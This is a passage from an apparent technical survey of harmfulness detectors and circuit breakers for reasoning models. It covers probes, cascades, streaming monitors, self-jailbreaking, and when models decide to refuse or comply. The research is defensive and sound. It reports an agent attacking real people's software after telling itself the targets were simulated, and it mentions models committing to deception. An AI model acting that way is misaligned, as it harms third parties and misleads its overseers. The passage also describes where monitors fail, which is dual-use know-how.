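| One exchange classifier | 150 |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a text classifier | 3.5 |

The cascade accounts for only part of the drop from 150 to 27.8. The updated larger classifier would have cut compute by a factor of three even if it had read everything, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade and other changes.

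The last step is easier to reconstruct. If the larger text classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the smaller one uses about a third of a unit. The smaller one reads every exchange and passes 10% of them to the larger one, for a total of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units per exchange. When the probe screens exchanges instead, nearly all the compute goes to the 5.5% that reach the larger classifier, so the total is about 0.055 units, roughly eight times less.

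The probe adds very little computation because the protected model has already computed the hidden states. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of Google's Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even a small separate model, Gemma 3 4B, takes about 8 billion. However, a probe works only on the model whose hidden states it was trained on, so a developer has to train a new one for each model. The cascade also misses any harmful exchange that the probe scores as harmless throughout, because the larger classifier is never run on it.

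### Why the probe and the classifier make different errors

Two detectors are worth combining only if they tend to fail on different exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues ranked the stored attacks by each detector's score. The probe's ranking was less similar to the Haiku-based classifier's than the two text classifiers' rankings were to each other, although all three detectors were trained on the same kind of data. Combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers, and used less compute.

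The likely reason is that their inputs differ. A text classifier receives only the words and must infer their meaning. The probe uses the internal state of the model producing those words, which presumably represents what disguised language stands for, since the model needs that information to write a coherent answer. However, the probe only computes a weighted sum, so it may fail to distinguish a harmful subject from a harmful purpose. Consistent with this, it flagged more harmless scientific questions than the text classifiers did. The second stage can correct such mistakes.

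Cunningham and colleagues chose the mixing weights for this comparison using the test set, which normally inflates results. This probably made little difference here, since equal weights did nearly as well.

### Labelling smaller pieces of text

Zou and colleagues labelled the training data for their 2024 harmfulness probes more crudely, treating every token of a response from the circuit breaker set as harmful and every token from the retain set as harmless. Each probe read a single layer, the 16th in Mistral-7B and the last in Llama-3-8B. On Mistral-7B, the linear probe still cut average attack success from 80.6% to 19.0%, and a small neural network cut it to 14.3%, compared with 11.2% for rerouting at a similar over-refusal rate. They attribute much of this reduction to checking throughout the response, which gives even a rough probe many chances to detect harm.

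Li and colleagues wanted labels for individual tokens. They first looked for words to which an uncensored model gave a much higher probability than a safety-trained one did, then tried using a strong language model to pick out the harmful words. Neither method gave sensible results when they checked by hand, so they settled on a rule of thumb. A language model labels each sentence, and every content word in a harmful sentence, such as a noun, verb or adjective, counts as harmful. In "Install the app while she sleeps", the rule marks "install", "app" and "sleeps" but not "the", "while" and "she".

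The resulting dataset, FineHarm, has about 29,000 prompts with responses. Even in harmful responses to harmful prompts, only 46% of sentences and 33% of words are labelled harmful. A detector that treats every token of such a response as harmful, as Zou and colleagues' probes did in training, would misclassify about two thirds of the words by these labels.

FineHarm trains the Streaming Content Monitor, a language model with two outputs. One scores each token and the other scores the complete response from its last token. The loss has three parts:

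L = α · L_tok + (1 − α) · L_hol + β · L_logic

L_tok and L_hol are ordinary cross-entropy for the token scores and the whole-response score, and α and β set the balance. The third part ties the two outputs together:

L_logic = −log(1 − c_hol + c_hol · c_tok)

Here c_hol is the probability that the whole response is harmful, and c_tok is the highest score of any token in it. If c_hol is 0.9 and no token scores above 0.1, the penalty is at least 1.66. If the highest token score is 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.09. This trains the monitor to score a response as harmful only if it also scores at least one token as harmful. Only L_tok enforces the reverse rule, that a harmless response contains no harmful tokens, because this penalty is zero whenever c_hol is zero.

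Li and colleagues discarded the whole-response output after training. The monitor scores each token as it appears and stops the response once it has counted k harmful tokens, with k between 1 and 10. The researchers measured performance with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and for harmless responses.

| Size of Qwen2.5 model | Trained and tested on complete text | Same model on partial text | Streaming Content Monitor |
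|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 95.7 | 88.8 | 95.6 |
| 1.5B | 98.2 | 87.8 | 97.9 |
| 7B | 92.8 | 78.6 | 97.5 |

The monitor roughly matched full-text detection at the two smaller model sizes and beat it at 7B. The 7B result may partly reflect a weak baseline, since the 7B full-text classifier did worse than the 1.5B one. On average, the monitor stopped harmful responses after 18% of their tokens, and it caught more than 80% of them within the first 30% of tokens. It still has to read harmless responses to the end.

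These figures come from FineHarm's test set, and the monitor did much worse on other data. In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the 7B version on three other collections of harmful and harmless responses, where its F1 for detecting harmful ones averaged 74.5. The two kinds of F1 differ slightly, but not enough to explain a gap of more than 20 points. Differences in how harm is defined in each collection may explain more of it, since the monitor scored 83.4 on one and 59.8 on another.

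Fang and colleagues also checked whether detectors stop generation too early. They compared the point at which each detector tripped with the first unsafe token, which human annotators had marked in 300 responses. The Streaming Content Monitor often tripped well before anything unsafe had appeared, as did the 8B streaming version of Qwen3Guard, a family of safety classifiers from Alibaba (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025).

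Fang and colleagues see this as a sign that both detectors react to isolated keywords, such as "app", that are harmless in most sentences. The FineHarm labels could well encourage this. Stopping early isn't always a mistake, though. Li and colleagues designed their training to anticipate what comes next, and their example is a response that first condemns poaching and then, at the word "However", turns towards instructions. Stopping at "However" would be a good prediction if harmful answers usually continued that way. Measuring where a detector stops harmful responses can't show whether it anticipates harm well or is just oversensitive, because an oversensitive detector's errors occur on harmless responses.

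The streaming version of Qwen3Guard scores the prompt and the response with separate outputs, and labels each token safe, controversial or unsafe. The controversial label covers cases where reasonable policies differ. An operator can treat it as unsafe in a service for children and as safe in one for adults, without retraining. In Fang and colleagues' tests, the 8B streaming version averaged 75.7 on responses and its full-text counterpart averaged 77.7, so judging partial text lowered the average by only two points.

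Their own method, NExT-Guard, needs no token labels. It starts from the full-text version of Qwen3Guard and breaks its hidden states down with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero. For each feature j, Fang and colleagues take its highest value in every example and compare harmful with harmless examples:

s_j = (μ_unsafe − μ_safe) / (σ_unsafe + σ_safe)

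Here μ is the average of those values and σ is their spread. The method typically keeps the 32 features with the highest s_j. At each new token, it adds up their values, weighted by s_j, and trips when the total passes a threshold. It tripped close to the points that the annotators marked.

NExT-Guard averaged 84.3 on responses, 7.3 points above the best streaming detector trained on token labels. The lead came from one dataset, SafeRLHF, where NExT-Guard scored 88.8 and the other detector scored 63.7. NExT-Guard was 3.4 points behind on one of the other two datasets and 0.2 points ahead on the other. Its better timing is therefore stronger evidence for the method than its average score.

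### Detection from the prompt alone

Some detectors finish before the model generates the first token of its answer. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, follow the hidden state at the last token of the prompt through the model's layers. For each layer, they find the direction that best separates harmful from harmless prompts, then measure how closely the hidden state aligns with it. With harmful prompts, the alignment tends to rise steadily from layer to layer, while with harmless ones it stays flat or wavers. The method measures this rise at a single token, so it doesn't track how a conversation develops.

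The HERALD detector summarises the alignment curve across the model's layers in seven numbers, such as its final height, how consistently it rises and the layer at which it first becomes high. A tiny classifier with 288 weights then uses these numbers to classify the prompt as harmful or safe. On the open model OLMo2-7B, HERALD reached an average F1 of 89.3 over eight sets of prompts. The final height alone gave 87.8, so most of the information is in the last layer, though the shape of the curve adds a little. HERALD was weakest on less explicit harm. For social stereotypes, the curves rose late and unevenly, and one direction per layer may be too simple to capture this kind of harm.

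Mohammad and Bayazıt also tested HERALD on Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on. Average F1 was 83.4, compared with 84.7 for the ordinary version. This shows that harmful prompts are still detectable from a reasoning model's hidden states, which is useful for refusing early. But HERALD classifies the prompt before the model begins to reason, so the result doesn't show whether harm can be detected in the reasoning trace. Mohammad and Bayazıt acknowledge that HERALD would miss harmful intent that emerges only through a long chain of reasoning.

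### When the text is a reasoning trace

Harm is harder to recognise from partial text when that text is a reasoning trace, because a trace can contain discussion of harm before ending in a refusal and may change direction several times.

Detectors built for answers lose accuracy on reasoning traces. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* includes a test on hand-labelled reasoning traces and responses. Llama Guard 4 scored an F1 of 59.3 and Llama Guard 3 scored 72.0. The best earlier classifier, PolyGuard, scored 81.1, and the full-text Qwen3Guard scored 84.0. Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label was especially useful here. An experimental 4B version without it scored 77.1, while a version with it that treated controversial text as unsafe scored 82.5. All these scores are for finished text, so a streaming detector would probably do worse.

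In *HarmThoughts*, Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) labelled 56,931 sentences from 1,018 traces by four open reasoning models. Each sentence gets one of 16 labels for its role in the trace. Ten labels are for harmful roles, such as overriding an impulse to refuse, inventing an innocent motive for the user or supplying dangerous details. Three are for roles that help keep the trace safe, such as noting a risk, and three are for neutral roles.

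The right label for a sentence can depend on what follows it. In the invented trace about the man and his girlfriend, the model writes, "That is covert surveillance and probably illegal." If the model then refuses, Kakkar and colleagues would label the sentence as acknowledging a risk. If it goes on to explain which apps stay hidden, they would label the same sentence "performative safety", a disclaimer that doesn't prevent harm. A streaming detector has to score the sentence before the model has written what comes next. Better training can improve the detector's guess about such sentences, but it can't reveal how the model will continue, so it may be safest to wait for another sentence or two.

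Kakkar and colleagues tested several kinds of probe on these labels. The probes had F1 scores between 0.70 and 0.85 (out of 1) when they only had to tell harmful sentences from all others. With all 16 labels, their scores fell to between 0.25 and 0.50. The best general-purpose language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with some worked examples, reached 0.56, and a small Llama model fine-tuned on the dataset reached 0.64.

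The low scores on 16 labels have several causes besides weak detectors. Some labels are rare. Only 296 sentences (0.5%) are labelled as overriding a refusal, the step that matters most in a self-jailbreak. Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied most of the labels and could see the full trace, while the detectors classified each sentence separately. Human annotators checked only 691 sentences, though they agreed well with one another.

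A circuit breaker may not need all 16 labels, since it only has to determine whether to act. But the easier two-way test leaves out the cases that matter most for false alarms. Kakkar and colleagues used only traces that earlier annotators had judged harmful or partly harmful, and sentences that push towards safety make up 8.5% of the dataset. The dataset contains almost no traces in which a model reasons carefully and at length about a harmful request and then declines it. A detector could score 0.85 on HarmThoughts and still interrupt many such traces.

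As with rerouting, mistakes become more likely in longer traces. The Streaming Content Monitor's count of harmful tokens never goes down. If it wrongly flagged one token in a thousand, a harmless trace of 10,000 tokens would collect about ten false flags, enough to trigger the monitor at any setting Li and colleagues tried. A running average avoids this by giving older evidence less weight, but it could also miss a harmful plan that the model spread thinly over many pages.

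HarmThoughts suggests that a detector would often get little warning if it instead watched for the reasoning that leads a model to comply. Kakkar and colleagues examined the five sentences before each trace first began to carry out the harmful task. In 70% of the traces that reached this point, those sentences contained neither caution nor any attempt to justify complying.

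## When in a reasoning trace is the choice to refuse or comply made?

A circuit breaker that acts before the reasoning trace begins avoids the computation of a long trace, but it works only if the start of the trace largely determines whether the model will refuse. If later reasoning can still change the outcome, the circuit breaker has to keep monitoring the trace. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 seem to support both views, but much of the conflict comes from conflating predicting an outcome, causing it, and describing the text that comes before it.

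### Predicting the outcome from the first token

Ri and colleagues make the strongest case that the choice is made early. They tested four open models (Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and gpt-oss-20b). The harmful prompts were difficult, mostly jailbreaks, and the harmless ones came from collections built to provoke unnecessary refusals. For the probe experiment, they expanded the harmless set from 2,885 prompts to 6,750. Each model wrote one trace and answer per prompt, and they counted an answer as a refusal if at least three of four safety classifiers labelled it as one.

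They then trained a linear probe to predict that label from the final-layer hidden state at the first token of the trace. They report its AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen refusal higher than a randomly chosen compliance. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if two refusals score 0.9 and 0.4 and two compliances score 0.6 and 0.1, the refusal scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

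When Ri and colleagues evaluated the probe on harmful and harmless prompts separately, its AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95. With a threshold added, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliances) was 76% to 88%. A second probe that saw only the first word, not the hidden state, did little better than guessing, which makes sense because the first word hardly varies. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models nearly always opened with a word like "Okay", even when they went on to refuse.

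Ri and colleagues also trained probes at 20 points in the prompt. The signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply just before the trace began.

But a good prediction doesn't show that the model has already chosen. A probe that measured only how blatant a request is would predict refusals well, even if the model worked out its response afresh in every trace. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) demonstrates a related problem on logic puzzles with several candidate answers. Just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate, a probe could identify that candidate 97% of the time, but a probe for the final answer was right only 22% of the time, close to chance. A probe that seems to detect a decision may therefore be detecting the next word. The pattern reversed with another model and task, where the final answer was easier to read. The first-word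 control makes this error unlikely in Ri and colleagues' experiment, but good predictions there still don't show that the model had already chosen.

An AUROC in this range is also possible when the outcome of many prompts is undecided. For example, a model might always refuse 30 of 100 prompts, always answer another 30, and refuse the other 40 half the time, depending on the trace. A perfect probe could score these three groups 1, 0 and 0.5. Its AUROC would be 0.92 and its balanced accuracy 80%, both within the ranges that Ri and colleagues report, even though the outcome would depend on the trace for 40% of the prompts.

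### What later reasoning changes

Two further experiments by Ri and colleagues test the trace itself. In the first, they sampled eight traces for each prompt, cut each one after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of its length, and sampled eight final answers from each shortened trace. If q is the share of those answers that are refusals, the continuation variance is the average of

4q(1 − q)

The factor of 4 makes the maximum 1, which occurs when refusals and compliances are equally common. If 95% of the answers are refusals, the value is 4 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.19. If all are refusals or all are compliances, it is 0.

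The average was already below 0.2 after 20% of the trace and fell further as the traces grew, so by then the model usually gives the same kind of answer each time. A minority of cases could still be undecided, however. If four fifths of the shortened traces each always led to the same outcome and the rest were equally likely to lead to refusal or compliance, the measured average would be only about 0.18.

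The measure also compares only answers from the same cut, so it can miss a reversal between cuts. If the model answers directly from the shortened trace, as the description suggests, it could comply all eight times at the 20% mark and refuse all eight times at the end, and the continuation variance would be zero at both points. Such reversals can't be very common, because switching the trace on changed the usual outcome for only 3% to 30% of prompts, depending on the model and prompt type.

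In the second experiment, Ri and colleagues took four traces for each of 500 prompts and had three frontier models label every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of the traces changed stance at least once. For each change, they sampled 100 answers from the trace as it stood before the change and 100 from the trace just after it.

Between 71% and 92% of the changes had no statistically significant effect on the refusal rate. About three quarters happened when at least 95% of the answers already agreed. Changes that did have an effect nearly always pushed the outcome in the direction the text suggested.

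| Model | Changes of stance per trace | Changes with a significant effect, per trace | Share with an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.20 | 0.10 | 8% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1.43 | 0.19 | 13% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.14 | 21% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.32 | 0.09 | 28% |

gpt-oss-20b wavered least but had the largest share of changes that mattered. A trace that goes back and forth is therefore poor evidence that the model is still undecided between refusing and complying.

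### Evidence that the trace matters

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether the reasoning trace determines if a model refuses or complies. They gave four open models 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts, sampling five traces per prompt and five answers per trace. They scored each answer with StrongREJECT, from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. If the prompt alone determined the outcome, answers from different traces should vary no more than answers from the same trace.

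| Model | Average standard deviation, all answers to a prompt | Average standard deviation, answers from one trace |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Part of this fall comes from how the standard deviations are calculated. If one answer in 25 complies by chance, the standard deviation is 0.196 over all 25 answers but averages only 0.08 within the five groups of five, even though the trace made no difference. This could explain much of the modest fall for Qwen3-8B, but not the near disappearance of variation in gpt-oss-20b.

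Individual prompts give clearer evidence. For some prompts, a model complied every time after one trace and refused every time after another, which would almost never happen by chance. Yamaguchi and colleagues took 32 such prompts for each of two models, gpt-oss-20b and the distilled Llama model. They kept the first sentence of a trace, then the first two, and so on, and had the model rewrite the rest ten times at each step.

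In the distilled Llama model, the first sentence of the reasoning trace often made either refusal or compliance nearly certain. On one request about identity theft, the model refused almost every time when the opening referred to someone else asking the question, and it complied after most openings that treated the task as its own problem. The same sentences had broadly similar effects on the distilled Qwen model, which learned from the same teacher. In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome settled gradually over the trace. Unlike the distilled models, gpt-oss-20b was trained with rewards for reasoning about safety policies. It is also larger, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

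In ordinary chat models, a single direction in the hidden states largely controls refusal. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, used this direction to separate the effect of the trace from that of the hidden states. They took 100 harmful requests that the distilled Llama model refused and shifted its hidden states along the direction, away from refusal.

| Hidden states shifted? | Trace | Requests answered |
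|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original | 39% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | Written anew under the shift | 94% |
| No | The trace written under the shift | 48% |

Shifting the hidden states produced compliance far more often without the original trace, so that trace helped maintain the refusal. The new trace was enough to produce compliance in about half of cases after the researchers stopped altering the hidden states. Refusal in this model therefore depends on both the trace and the hidden states. The experiment covers one model and only requests it normally refuses, so it can't show how often the trace changes the outcome in ordinary use.

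### Recognising harm and complying anyway

In a self-jailbreak, a reasoning model recognises that a request is harmful, then generates an excuse the user never gave and complies. In the invented trace about the man who wants to track his girlfriend, a self-jailbreak could begin with the sentence "But he may just be worried about her."

*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) reports this behaviour in nine open models after training on subjects such as mathematics and code. Before this training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 plainly harmful requests. Afterwards, they did so for 60% to 95%. Between 20% and 60% of the harmful answers followed a trace with at least one self-jailbreaking sentence. Yong and Bach also asked three of the trained models to classify the requests. These models labelled 95% to 99% of them as unsafe, so they could still recognise harm.

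*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports higher shares, but it defines self-jailbreak more broadly. On 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts, self-jailbreak accounted for nearly 80% of the unsafe answers analysed from Qwen3-32B and 93.7% of those from DeepSeek-R1. In more than half of these cases, the model treated a warning as enough to make the answer acceptable. In most of the others, it reinterpreted the request as innocent. A model that was going to comply from the start could easily add a warning, so many of these traces may contain no switch from refusing to complying.

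Counting self-jailbreaking sentences in traces that lead to harmful answers also doesn't show that they cause the harm, because the same sentences may be common in traces that end in refusal. Yong and Bach provide a rare comparison. After they added some safety examples to one model's training, about 37% of its safe responses still followed traces with self-jailbreaking sentences.

They also ran a causal test on 102 cases, regenerating each self-jailbreaking sentence until the replacement contained no excuses. The original sentences moved the model's hidden states towards compliance by an average of 3.1 units and lowered a measure of perceived harmfulness by 2.9. The replacements changed both by 0.2 or less. The test shows that the original sentences affected the model's internal state, but it didn't measure how often replacing one would have changed the final answer.

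In a separate test, Yong and Bach raised perceived harmfulness in the model's hidden states just after a self-jailbreaking sentence. The model then refused more often, so intervening at that point can still work.

### Do the two pictures conflict?

| Work | Models | Prompts | Main measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ri and colleagues | Four, 7B to 20B | Hard harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes | How well the start predicts the outcome, and how often later text changes it |
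| Yamaguchi and colleagues | Four, 7B to 20B | Harmful and borderline requests | How far the outcome depends on which trace the model writes |
| Yang, Meier and colleagues | One, 8B | 100 requests the model refused | Effects of changing the hidden states and the trace |
| Yong and Bach | Nine, 0.6B to 32B | 313 plainly harmful requests | Excuses in the trace, and their effect on hidden states |
| Mao and colleagues | Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, 8B to 671B | 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts | Recognition of harm in traces that led to unsafe answers |

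The results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. Both of the first two studies tested Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, and in Yamaguchi and colleagues' data these models' answers to a given prompt vary little. That fits Ri and colleagues' finding that the outcome is usually predictable. The trace matters for prompts whose outcome is not already settled, which Yamaguchi and colleagues deliberately selected for their sentence experiment. Even on those prompts, the distilled Llama model's first sentence often determined whether it refused or complied, well within the first 20% of the trace that Ri and colleagues allow.

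The trace can also be necessary even when its outcome is predictable. A model might need to write out its reasons before it refuses, yet write much the same reasons every time. A probe would then predict the refusal from the first token, although removing the trace could change the result. Yang, Meier and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since the model refused all 100 requests but its trace made those refusals harder to overturn.

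Ri and colleagues describe gpt-oss-20b's traces as mostly carrying out a choice already made, while Yamaguchi and colleagues see the model deciding gradually on the prompts they selected. Both could be right if such prompts are uncommon. A direct test would run both experiments on the same prompts and report for how many the choice is still undecided at each sentence.

Two other studies place the critical moment at opposite ends of the trace. Yang, Yu and colleagues found that distilled models had a refusal signal close to that of matching chat models while reading a harmful prompt, but the signal dropped at the first generated token. Forcing a single safety-related word at that position cut harmful answers from 37% to 4% on the distilled Llama model and from 49% to 20% on the distilled Qwen model, which is causal evidence that the start of the trace affects whether the model complies.

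By contrast, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, found that a probe's refusal score stayed high through most of the trace and collapsed at the tokens that close it. Disabling about 3% of the attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between tokens, brought attack success below 10% in poorly protected models. But the late drop was small or absent in models that resist attacks better, including Phi and Qwen3. Because the probe was trained to separate refusals of harmful requests from ordinary answers to harmless ones, its high scores in the middle of a trace could partly reflect a harmful subject rather than an intention to refuse.

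### Larger models and other choices

Nearly all the experiments that intervene in a trace use open models with 20 billion parameters or fewer, because researchers need access to the raw trace and often to the hidden states. Mao and colleagues analysed DeepSeek-R1, which is far larger, but they only described the text it produced.

In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), switching reasoning on changed the overall rate of non-compliance by at most 1.5 percentage points in four frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3. This is only indirect evidence about when models choose to refuse or comply, and changes on individual prompts could have cancelled out.

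Anthropic's Mythos 5, working as an agent, attacked real people's software during a security test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, replayed versions of the incident in simulation. Six of the seven models tested often continued the attack in situations where, when asked separately, they said it would harm real people. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack included explicit reasoning about harm. When models did reason about harm, they often then stated that the targets were simulated. This resembles a self-jailbreak, but the models were pursuing a long task and came up with the harmful step themselves, without the user requesting it.

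The timing also varies with the kind of choice. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could often predict whether a model would call a tool before it had written any reasoning. Altering the hidden states reversed the choice in 7% to 79% of cases, and the model often justified the new choice in its trace instead of resisting it. *The Point of No Return* (2026) found that models often commit to deception around the final third of the trace. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a model deciding whether to intervene showed little sign of its choice until the end of its reasoning, when a probe's AUROC rose to 0.98. Results on refusing a request may therefore not carry over to an agent that forms a harmful plan partway through a task.

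### When a circuit breaker should act

If the model makes the choice early, the best place for a circuit breaker to act is the last token of the prompt or the first token of the trace. The probe that Ri and colleagues trained predicts whether the model will comply, not whether the request is harmful. Compliance is the right response to a harmless request, so a circuit breaker would also need a separate harm signal. At 76% to 88% accuracy, the probe would make too many mistakes to be the only basis for stopping a response, so it would be better suited to the first stage of a cascade.

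Acting early can also make a model refuse many more harmless requests. Yang, Yu and colleagues trained a single artificial token to insert at the start of the trace. On the distilled Qwen model, the token cut harmful answers to plain requests from 49% to 5% but raised over-refusal on XSTest from 13% to 37%. On the distilled Llama model, over-refusal rose less, from 5% to 12%. The token protected less well against jailbreaks, perhaps because these can disguise the harm before the trace begins.

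If self-jailbreak causes most failures, the circuit breaker should instead act at the sentence where the model overrides its own judgement, which could preserve the useful reasoning before it. That sentence is hard to identify. On Qwen3-8B, a circuit breaker that tripped at every change of stance would act about 12 times for each change that significantly affected the outcome. It would also miss traces that move towards compliance without visible hesitation, which were common in HarmThoughts. A detector for excuses is therefore more useful as a source of evidence than as the only trigger for the circuit breaker.

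Monitoring the whole trace is safest while the timing of the choice remains uncertain, but the detector needs to account for position. Ri and colleagues measured the difference between the average hidden states of traces that ended in refusal and those that ended in compliance, relative to the spread within each group. In all nine models, the two groups were easiest to separate at the start and end of the trace. A signal halfway through may therefore be weak only because the model is discussing details, even if the danger remains.

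A practical design would check the prompt, keep a running score through the trace, and make a firmer judgement when the trace ends, because the detector then has all the reasoning and the user has not yet seen any of the answer. With an agent, the same judgement has to come before each tool call.

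## What happens when a reasoning trace is cut short or redirected?

When a circuit breaker trips during a reasoning trace, the software running the model can end the thinking and force an answer, delete the most recent part and regenerate it, or insert text and let the model continue. All three options leave the model's weights unchanged but differ in the text the model continues from, which everything it writes afterwards depends on.

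### What is left in the context

In the invented trace about the man who wants to track his girlfriend, the circuit breaker might trip after the third sentence, in which the model excuses him and considers explaining which apps stay hidden.

| Action | Text the model continues from |
|---|---|
| End the thinking | The request, all three sentences and the marker that closes the trace |
| Delete and resample | The request and the first two sentences |
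| Insert text | The request, all three sentences and a reminder |

If the software ends the thinking here, the model starts its answer right after a plan to explain hidden apps, with no more room to reconsider it. Using traces written under altered hidden states, Yang, Meier and colleagues showed that text like this can steer a model by itself.

Deleting the last stretch removes the excuse but keeps whatever led up to it, so the model may write the same excuse again. If the software always picks the likeliest token, it certainly will. With random sampling, the result depends on how strongly the model leans towards complying. Suppose a share h of its possible continuations is harmful, and a check catches a share c of those with no false alarms. If the software keeps trying until a continuation passes, the share of harmful ones among those it accepts is

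h(1 − c) / (1 − hc)

With a check that catches 80%, this is 17% when half the continuations are harmful, but 64% when nine in ten are.

After a reminder is inserted, the harmful passage stays in the context and can still influence what the model writes. In *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) examined attention, the mechanism by which the calculation at one token draws on earlier tokens, and found that tokens in a trace draw mostly on other parts of the trace and much less on the prompt. This would explain why a safety sentence has more effect inside the trace than in the prompt, but a harmful passage in the trace presumably has the same advantage. They also found that insertions worked less well in the middle or near the end of a trace than at the start, and they suspect that reasoning becomes harder to redirect the longer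 it has followed a bad path.

### Ending the thinking

ZeroThink closes the reasoning trace as soon as it opens. This prevents any reasoning, which is the surest way to keep harmful reasoning out of the context. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEPATH*, tested ZeroThink on five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They compared it with the training-free version of their own method, SafePath, which starts every trace with "Let's think about safety first" and lets the model continue.

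Each cell in the table gives the average harmfulness score on two sets of harmful requests, followed by the average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science.

| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into | No intervention | Trace closed at once | SafePath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 55.0 / 52.2 | 6.9 / 37.0 | 38.9 / 49.5 |
| Qwen-7B | 45.3 / 65.3 | 4.3 / 47.3 | 18.5 / 64.7 |
| Llama-8B | 36.8 / 62.7 | 4.1 / 57.2 | 15.3 / 62.2 |
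| Qwen-14B | 32.9 / 75.6 | 4.3 / 45.5 | 13.3 / 76.1 |
| Qwen-32B | 25.9 / 74.9 | 3.0 / 55.2 | 11.8 / 74.1 |

Closing the reasoning trace gave the most protection but hurt performance the most. On competition mathematics, the 14B model's accuracy fell from 70% to 13%. The Llama model's accuracy fell much less, perhaps because it worked through the problems in its answer instead. Its running time barely changed, whereas the 7B Qwen model finished in less than a third of its usual time.

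A circuit breaker would more often cut a trace partway through. Ri and colleagues cut traces at fixed fractions of their length and made four models answer from the reasoning so far. With shorter traces, most of the models refused more harmful and harmless prompts alike, but gpt-oss-20b complied more often. Forcing the models to think past their natural stopping point changed little. Because the cuts didn't depend on the content of the trace, the experiment can't show what happens when software forces an answer just after a harmful passage.

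### A sentence at the start of every trace

Wu and colleagues define a thinking intervention as a function that takes the request and the unfinished trace and returns either nothing or a revised trace to replace it. In the simplest form, software detects a trigger, such as the word "wait" or the marker that opens the trace, and adds a fixed sentence after it. Their main safety test added "I am a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant." after the opening marker, so the intervention applied to every request.

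They tested it on XSTest, which contains 200 harmful requests and 250 innocent ones. Without the sentence, three distilled Qwen models refused fewer than 20% of the harmful requests. Adding it raised this by roughly 40 percentage points, while compliance with innocent requests fell by less than two points in the 14B and 32B models and by more in the 7B model. A longer safety instruction led the models to refuse more requests of both kinds. They also had a second language model monitor the trace and rewrite it based on what it contained. This sometimes worked better than the fixed sentence but needed more computing power.

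SafePath's sentence also works best at the start. When Jeung and colleagues put a similar one at the end of the trace, harmfulness scores were 30 points higher on the 7B Qwen model and 18 points higher on the Llama model. The wording matters too. Training the Llama model to open its traces with "I think it's a harmful request" lowered harmfulness on one test to 2.7, compared with 7.7 for a model trained on the SafePath sentence. But its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, was 48% instead of 84%. Opening with a verdict seems to stop the reasoning even when the request is plainly harmless.

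Untrained SafePath barely lowered average scores, but the Llama model's MATH-500 accuracy fell by ten points, and a gain on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, offset most of that drop. Jeung and colleagues tested ordinary mathematics, science, coding and exam questions, but not harmless requests that sound dangerous, where a safety reminder is most likely to worsen the answer.

### Choosing the moment

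ReasoningGuard, the method of Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Guard*, also acts on every request but waits until the model has restated the problem. It finds this point with attention. Some tokens, called attention sinks, receive far more attention from later tokens than their meaning would explain, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues argue that they mark the shift from one phase of reasoning to the next. For each token j in a window at the start of the trace, the software computes

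ā_j = average of A_h[i, j] over all heads h and all later tokens i in the window

Here A_h[i, j] is the attention weight from token i to token j in head h of the last layer. The reminder goes right after the token with the highest average attention. It begins with "Wait" and contains an instruction to be responsible and a question about whether the model should be answering at all. The window covers at most 25 tokens, so the reminder comes long before most harmful reasoning would appear.

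The software then samples ten short continuations and scores each by its tokens' attention to the reminder, giving later tokens more weight. It keeps the continuation with the highest score. High-scoring continuations were nearly always harmless, but low-scoring ones could be either harmless or harmful. Generation took 5% to 9% longer per token.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared the method with untrained SafePath and their own reconstruction of Thinking Intervention. The harm columns show averages for the final answers across two sets of requests and four kinds of attack. The accuracy columns show averages across MMLU exam questions, GPQA and MATH-500.

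| Method | Harm, Qwen-7B | Accuracy, Qwen-7B | Harm, Llama-8B | Accuracy, Llama-8B |
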